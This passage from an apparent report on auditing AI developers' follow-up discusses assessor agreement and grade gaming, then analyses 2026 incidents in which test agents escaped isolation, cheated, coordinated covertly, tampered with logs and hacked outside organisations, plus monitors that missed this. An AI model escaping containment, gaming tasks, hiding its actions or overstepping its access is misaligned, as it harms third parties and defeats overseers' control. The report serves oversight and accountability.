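The board should decide what each grade will lead to before it sees the result, because a release date may otherwise influence its choice. Homewood and colleagues list three possible responses when a developer fails a compliance review: delay nothing, delay certain actions until the company complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies in all areas. A board could apply the second to audits by delaying a model's release until every high-severity finding about that model has a verified repair.

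### Whether two assessors would agree

The grade depends on judgements such as whether an analysis is "adequate", and another assessor might judge differently. ORR's web page *Risk Management Maturity Model (RM3)* lists reducing "the risk of differing interpretation" among its aims, and ORR provides spreadsheets in which assessors match their evidence to each level. This suggests that ORR considers disagreement among its own inspectors a real problem, but it does not show how often they disagree or how much the spreadsheets help.

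An assessor can measure agreement directly by having a second person grade some or all of the sampled findings without seeing the first person's grades. Suppose both grade the analysis of all 23 findings.

| | Second assessor: adequate | Second assessor: inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| First assessor: adequate | 9 | 3 |
| First assessor: inadequate | 1 | 10 |

They agree on 19 of the 23, or 83 percent. Some of this would happen by luck. The first assessor accepts 12 analyses and the second accepts 10, so if each had picked that many at random, they would agree on about 50 percent. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

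κ = (0.826 − 0.497) / (1 − 0.497) ≈ 0.65.

A kappa of 0 means the assessors agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. At 0.65, the two assessors apply broadly the same standard but should discuss the four cases where they differ. They may find that "adequate" needs a clearer definition.

The disagreement does not affect this developer's level, because the second assessor's 10 adequate analyses are also far too few. It would matter for an audit near the bar. If one assessor accepted 21 of 23 analyses (91 percent) and the other accepted 20 (87 percent), the audit would pass level 2 only by the first assessor's count. The report should then call the result borderline and describe the disputed finding.

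Two assessors with similar habits can also agree and both be wrong. Replacing one of them every year or two brings in a fresh view while keeping someone who knows the systems. Rotation also gives assessors less to gain from being lenient towards the developer, but only if the new assessor comes from a different firm or someone other than the developer chooses the firm.

### Box-ticking and gaming

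Grading can become a formality. An assessor under time pressure could tick "adequate analysis" for any file that has text under the heading "Cause".

Published reasons make this harder. For every pass, the assessor should name the record or test that justified it, such as "Opened a test exception on 4 September; the firewall closed it after 24 hours". An assessor who did no test would have to invent one. Someone else can then repeat a few of the tests. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments set up an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Until such a body exists, a board could pay a second firm to check a sample of the first firm's work.

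Publishing the grade also gives the developer a reason to raise it in the easiest way, such as by recording many trivial findings. Suppose about 16 of this developer's 60 findings passed every stage, as the sample suggests. If its auditors added 60 findings about spelling mistakes in policies, and staff handled them all perfectly, 76 of 120 would pass and the share would rise from 26 to 63 percent. The assessor can prevent this by reporting serious and minor findings separately.

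Publication has a drawback even when nobody cheats. Homewood and colleagues note that staff may cooperate more openly when a review stays private. But outsiders then learn nothing, and the developer has less reason to act on the result. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public. For an internal audit, the public version could include the level, the results for each stage and the reasons, but leave out details that would help an attacker.

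The developer should be able to correct factual errors before publication, but the assessor has to grade the findings as they stood on the day of the sample. Brundage and colleagues note that a company may have the chance to repair problems before the auditor publishes the results. If this developer repaired the 17 sampled findings that had failed, all 23 would pass, and a grade based on them would be excellent. But the 37 findings the assessor never traced would be unchanged, and about 27 of them would probably still need work. The assessor can report the repairs as progress, but should draw a fresh sample before raising the grade.

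## What the public record of 2026 shows about follow-up at AI developers

Internal audit reports go to the company's board and are seldom published. Outsiders who want to know how AI developers deal with their problems have to use other documents. Incident reports are the nearest substitute, because a good one covers much of what an assessor looks for in an audit file.

But incident reports cover only failures that became known, and the company that had the incident decides what to include. They are also not a random sample of findings, so an outsider cannot use them to place a developer on the five-level scale.

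OpenAI and Anthropic both published long accounts of incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' computers during tests of hacking skill.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents, which work through long tasks on their own using software tools. Their test environments were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but some agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Most of these agents were running a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

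OpenAI published a technical report in August with enough dates for a reader to trace the incident backward.

| Date | What staff knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an evaluation in which agents were using a message board. On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it |
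| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They took it offline and began blocking the known routes |
| 7 July | Staff restarted the evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents had internet access again and built a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident |
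| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to the agents, and staff connected them with Hugging Face |

OpenAI's own monitoring led it to the agents, but only after the victim had gone public and about eight weeks after a team at OpenAI first saw the warning signs. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board, although responders had come across it in June. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the OpenAI blog post that accompanied the technical report, states that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, while the report states only that they "could have".

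The repair of 5 July was a corrective action that failed, although it would have looked like an exemplary closure in an action tracker. Staff acted within a day, removed exposed credentials, told the software's maker about the flaw and blocked the routes they knew about. Within about a day of the restart, the agents found another route through the same service. OpenAI says it had tested the isolated environment, but it does not describe a new test between the repair and the restart. A supervised trial, with the same models instructed to try to get out, might have revealed the route that staff had missed.

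### OpenAI's explanation and the outside investigation

OpenAI's analysis covers much more than a faulty software service. The company identified four patterns in the models' behaviour: cheating to get a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. It also blamed gaps in monitoring and weaknesses in how staff passed on early warnings.

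Some evidence fits the claim that impossible tasks drove the agents to look elsewhere. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. However, agents would probably discuss hard tasks more than easy ones in any case.

The company also reviewed millions of past model runs for the same behaviour and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had increased during one of the training runs behind the research model. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work with this family of models. Six days later they found another version and shut that down too. An assessor would ask how staff had missed it the first time.

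Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on the same day as OpenAI's. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board to help each other cheat, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents also tried to tamper with logs.

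The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI set the period they examined. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the warnings of May and June. METR (2026) lists other exclusions, including OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. The investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in July, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's corrective actions work.

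In an update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) says that CrowdStrike, a security company, and other advisers were also checking its understanding of what the models had done. CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers, so it was less independent than the unpaid investigators.

### What OpenAI changed and what it promised

In the technical report's plan of action, the heading "Changes made" covers work at very different stages. Some of it was complete or in force by late August. OpenAI had removed the software service from the research environment where the agents ran. It also required monitoring of the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, in all training and evaluations where a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. (GPT-5.6 Sol was the other model involved in the intrusion.)

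Other items under the same heading were still in development, including a tool to stop any evaluation across the company and written criteria for when staff must escalate a model's behaviour. The criteria address the failures of May and June most directly. Until they were ready, OpenAI had an interim rule that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If staff had rated the June alert as severe, this rule would have required them to pause the evaluation, because the alert was genuine.

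OpenAI also tested its new monitoring on the records of the incident and concluded that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI says it improved its monitoring of this kind of behaviour during the investigation, with the benefit of hindsight, so the test, though useful, resembles retesting a model on the prompts that engineers used to repair it.

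OpenAI says the repairs went through its usual safety governance. It names an internal group of safety leaders that advises management and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Neither is an internal audit team as Schuett defines the term.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that the company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. In these incidents, its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations.

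The tests came from Irregular, a contractor. In each, the model was given a fictional company to attack and told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, three days after it identified the incidents. The two organisations it could reach at first had not noticed the incidents.

Anthropic found the incidents itself, but a competitor's disclosure prompted the search, and the earliest case had gone unnoticed for about three months. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to the company that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would have caught them. Anthropic's later account supports him. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 31 August, says that a large security effort in the spring had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party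 evaluations above all". The company had generally reviewed only a sample of their transcripts after the fact.

Casar also asked whether Anthropic could now confirm that there were only three incidents. About a week later, Anthropic disclosed a fourth, from January. Its July search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for an outside review by METR.

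Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is a far better examination of the extent of condition than the first, but finding four out of four is limited evidence of how many such incidents the search could detect. Even if the four were a random sample of all such incidents, the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate would be 40 to 100 percent. They were not, because the staff who designed the search already knew what those incidents looked like.

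### A cause that changed between July and September

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. Its explanation was that the models were wrong about their situation because the instructions were wrong. By September the company had withdrawn this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

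Staff revised their first explanation after testing what else should be true if it was correct. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. It had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated. If that belief explained its actions, stronger evidence that the environment was real should have changed them. Staff reran the model from points in the transcript with such evidence added, and its behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. They concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task.

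A separate incident also shows that the open connection cannot be the whole cause. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so closing the connection in Irregular's tests would not have prevented those actions.

Anthropic says it found no single root cause, but it names one of its own decisions as having contributed. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Employees found the version without them more usable, and the company chose that one. It now calls removing the exercises a mistake. In a later comparison, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, and a version trained with more such exercises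 averaged about 2.8. The test used only 12 invented scenarios, scored by another AI model. Still, Anthropic published evidence for a cause that reflects badly on its own decision.

### What Anthropic changed, and how it tested the changes

Some of the measures in the 31 August post changed systems. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own evaluations, while it built a new program. If a model tries to leave its test environment, the program blocks the attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved high-risk tests to more strongly isolated environments. It paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still paused at the end of August.

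Other measures depend on people carrying them out. Anthropic asked outside testers to follow a set of practices, such as verifying isolation before every evaluation, checking that each task has a solution, and telling a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". It says outside evaluations have resumed with these practices in place. An assessor would want to see the verification records from Irregular and the other testers.

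Anthropic also admits that human reviewers dismissed correct flags that its automated monitors had raised on some flawed training environments. It was tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. The change addresses the fault, but only a later sample of dismissed flags can show whether reviewers have become more careful.

The company tested several of its monitors on the records of the incidents. The new blocking program reliably caught the behaviour. An older monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. When staff removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. A company that wanted only a favourable result could have left this test out. The test also gives engineers a specific fault to repair and a baseline for measuring the repair.

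Anthropic also tested newer models in a simulated version of the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 percent. The newer models always wrote first, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30 percent figure may overstate what they would do on the real internet. But an assessor could not close a finding on this evidence, because the behaviour has become less common but has not stopped.

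### Faults that come from a contractor

The contractor Irregular built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents, so a full search for the extent of condition would include Irregular's work for other developers. Anthropic could search only its own transcripts, and it encouraged other companies to search theirs.

If several developers had incidents in Irregular's tests, a shared cause would be likely, with at least two possibilities. Irregular's standard setup might leave connections open, in which case one repair at Irregular would help every client. Or each developer might have misunderstood what Irregular was providing. Anthropic's July post mentions both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding between the two companies. The contract and network settings for each client would show who was supposed to close the connection. Until someone has compared them, each developer should run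 its own test of the isolation.

A different gap at Anthropic also involved contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters against help with biological weapons did not cover these chats between May 2025 and April 2026, and that the company disclosed this in its August Risk Report, a published assessment of its own models and safeguards. Two cases do not establish a pattern, but they give an auditor reason to check every safeguard separately wherever outside firms or workers use a developer's models.

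### The answers side by side

The table uses the two companies' own documents from July to September 2026. "Not public" means that those documents do not give the answer.

| Question | OpenAI: Hugging Face intrusion | Anthropic: four incidents in evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer find it itself? | Partly. Its own alert led to the agents, but Hugging Face had already announced the incident | Yes, but only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search |
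| Did it give a cause beyond misconfiguration? | Yes: the models' training, impossible tasks, missing monitoring and poor escalation | Only in part in July; yes by September, though no single root cause |
| Did it examine the extent of condition? | Yes, in millions of past runs; a full list of what it found is not public | Yes, on the second attempt; the position of Irregular's other clients is not public |
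| Which actions changed systems? | Removal of the software service, stronger isolation, wider monitoring | Real-time blocking, stronger isolation, repair or removal of flawed training environments |
| Which actions changed documents or procedures? | Escalation criteria, still in development in August | Practices for outside testers; records of compliance are not public |
| Did it verify an effect? | It tested monitoring on the July records; results of live tests of the new isolation are not public | It tested monitors on the incidents and newer models in simulations, with mixed results |
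| Did the fault recur? | Yes, three days after the repair of 5 July | Yes, in four incidents from January onwards, before anyone noticed the open connection |

Both companies do best at analysing causes. They are weaker at detection, since each needed someone else's announcement to recognise what had happened. Their evidence that repairs worked comes mainly from replaying old incidents and running simulations, which do not replace a test of the live system.

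### Two readings of the same record

The developers can argue that their responses show follow-up working. OpenAI paused some of its training and was still holding back its largest planned training run when it published its report in August. Anthropic paused tests and training environments. These steps took time and money, so they are harder to fake than a new policy. Both companies let outsiders examine the incidents and published details that embarrassed them. OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic to find its own incidents, much as the NRC expects a nuclear plant to learn from problems elsewhere.

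Critics can point to the same dates. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. OpenAI's first repair lasted about three days. An organisation that an Anthropic model attacked in April could not have heard about it from Anthropic until late July. Casar adds that unless Anthropic releases the logs, nobody outside the company can check its claim that its normal safeguards would have stopped the attacks. Anthropic has since released the Mythos 5 transcript and the results of its tests on the first three incidents, which partly answers this objection.

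The critics are more persuasive about detection and early response, because the dates come from the developers themselves, but the developers are more persuasive about analysis. The pauses count for less than either side might suggest. A pause is an interim safeguard that prevents harm while it lasts, and what happens afterward depends on what staff repaired in the meantime.

Neither company can treat the problem as a few bad configurations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right,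 a developer could complete every action on its security list and still see the behaviour return in another form.

### What outsiders can grade

An outsider can use published documents to grade a company's reasoning about what caused a problem, put the dates in order and compare what the company wrote in July with what it wrote in September. Testing whether the new controls block a connection requires access, so the public depends on reviewers who have it, and their terms of access vary widely.

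Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's internal Risk Report for their METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR saw far more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an 11-week study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this study is separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents.

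A third arrangement began in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees now have office space, company computers and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval.

| Outside review | What the reviewers could see | What the developer could withhold |
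|---|---|---|
| Wijk and colleagues at OpenAI, August | Records of the agents' behaviour, over six days on site | Material outside the agreed scope, and redacted details |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic, October | The internal Risk Report only | The whole review, though it withheld nothing |
| METR on the pace of research at Anthropic, November | Extensive internal data and interviews | Any non-public information; it redacted most of the key evidence |
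| METR's team inside Anthropic, from October | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors see | Limited categories, such as customer data and some details of model design |

The case for redaction has some merit. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing what drives the acceleration would help other companies go faster and increase the risks that worry METR. He also promises a report with new safety and security measures. The argument for secrecy is narrower for incidents. A company may need to hide a flaw until it is repaired, but it can still publish the repair date, who tested the repair and whether it passed.

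Outside reviewers can also follow one disagreement through successive reports. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* argues that the February edition did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An assessor inside the company could treat the February criticism as a finding and ask who was responsible for it, what staff changed in response, and who decided that the change was enough.

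There is less outside evidence about other developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Google and Meta as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside the companies during a single month. Grading follow-up would require a return visit. For the incidents at Anthropic, METR could test whether one of the August measures, such as the blocking program, stops an escape attempt its designers have never seen.
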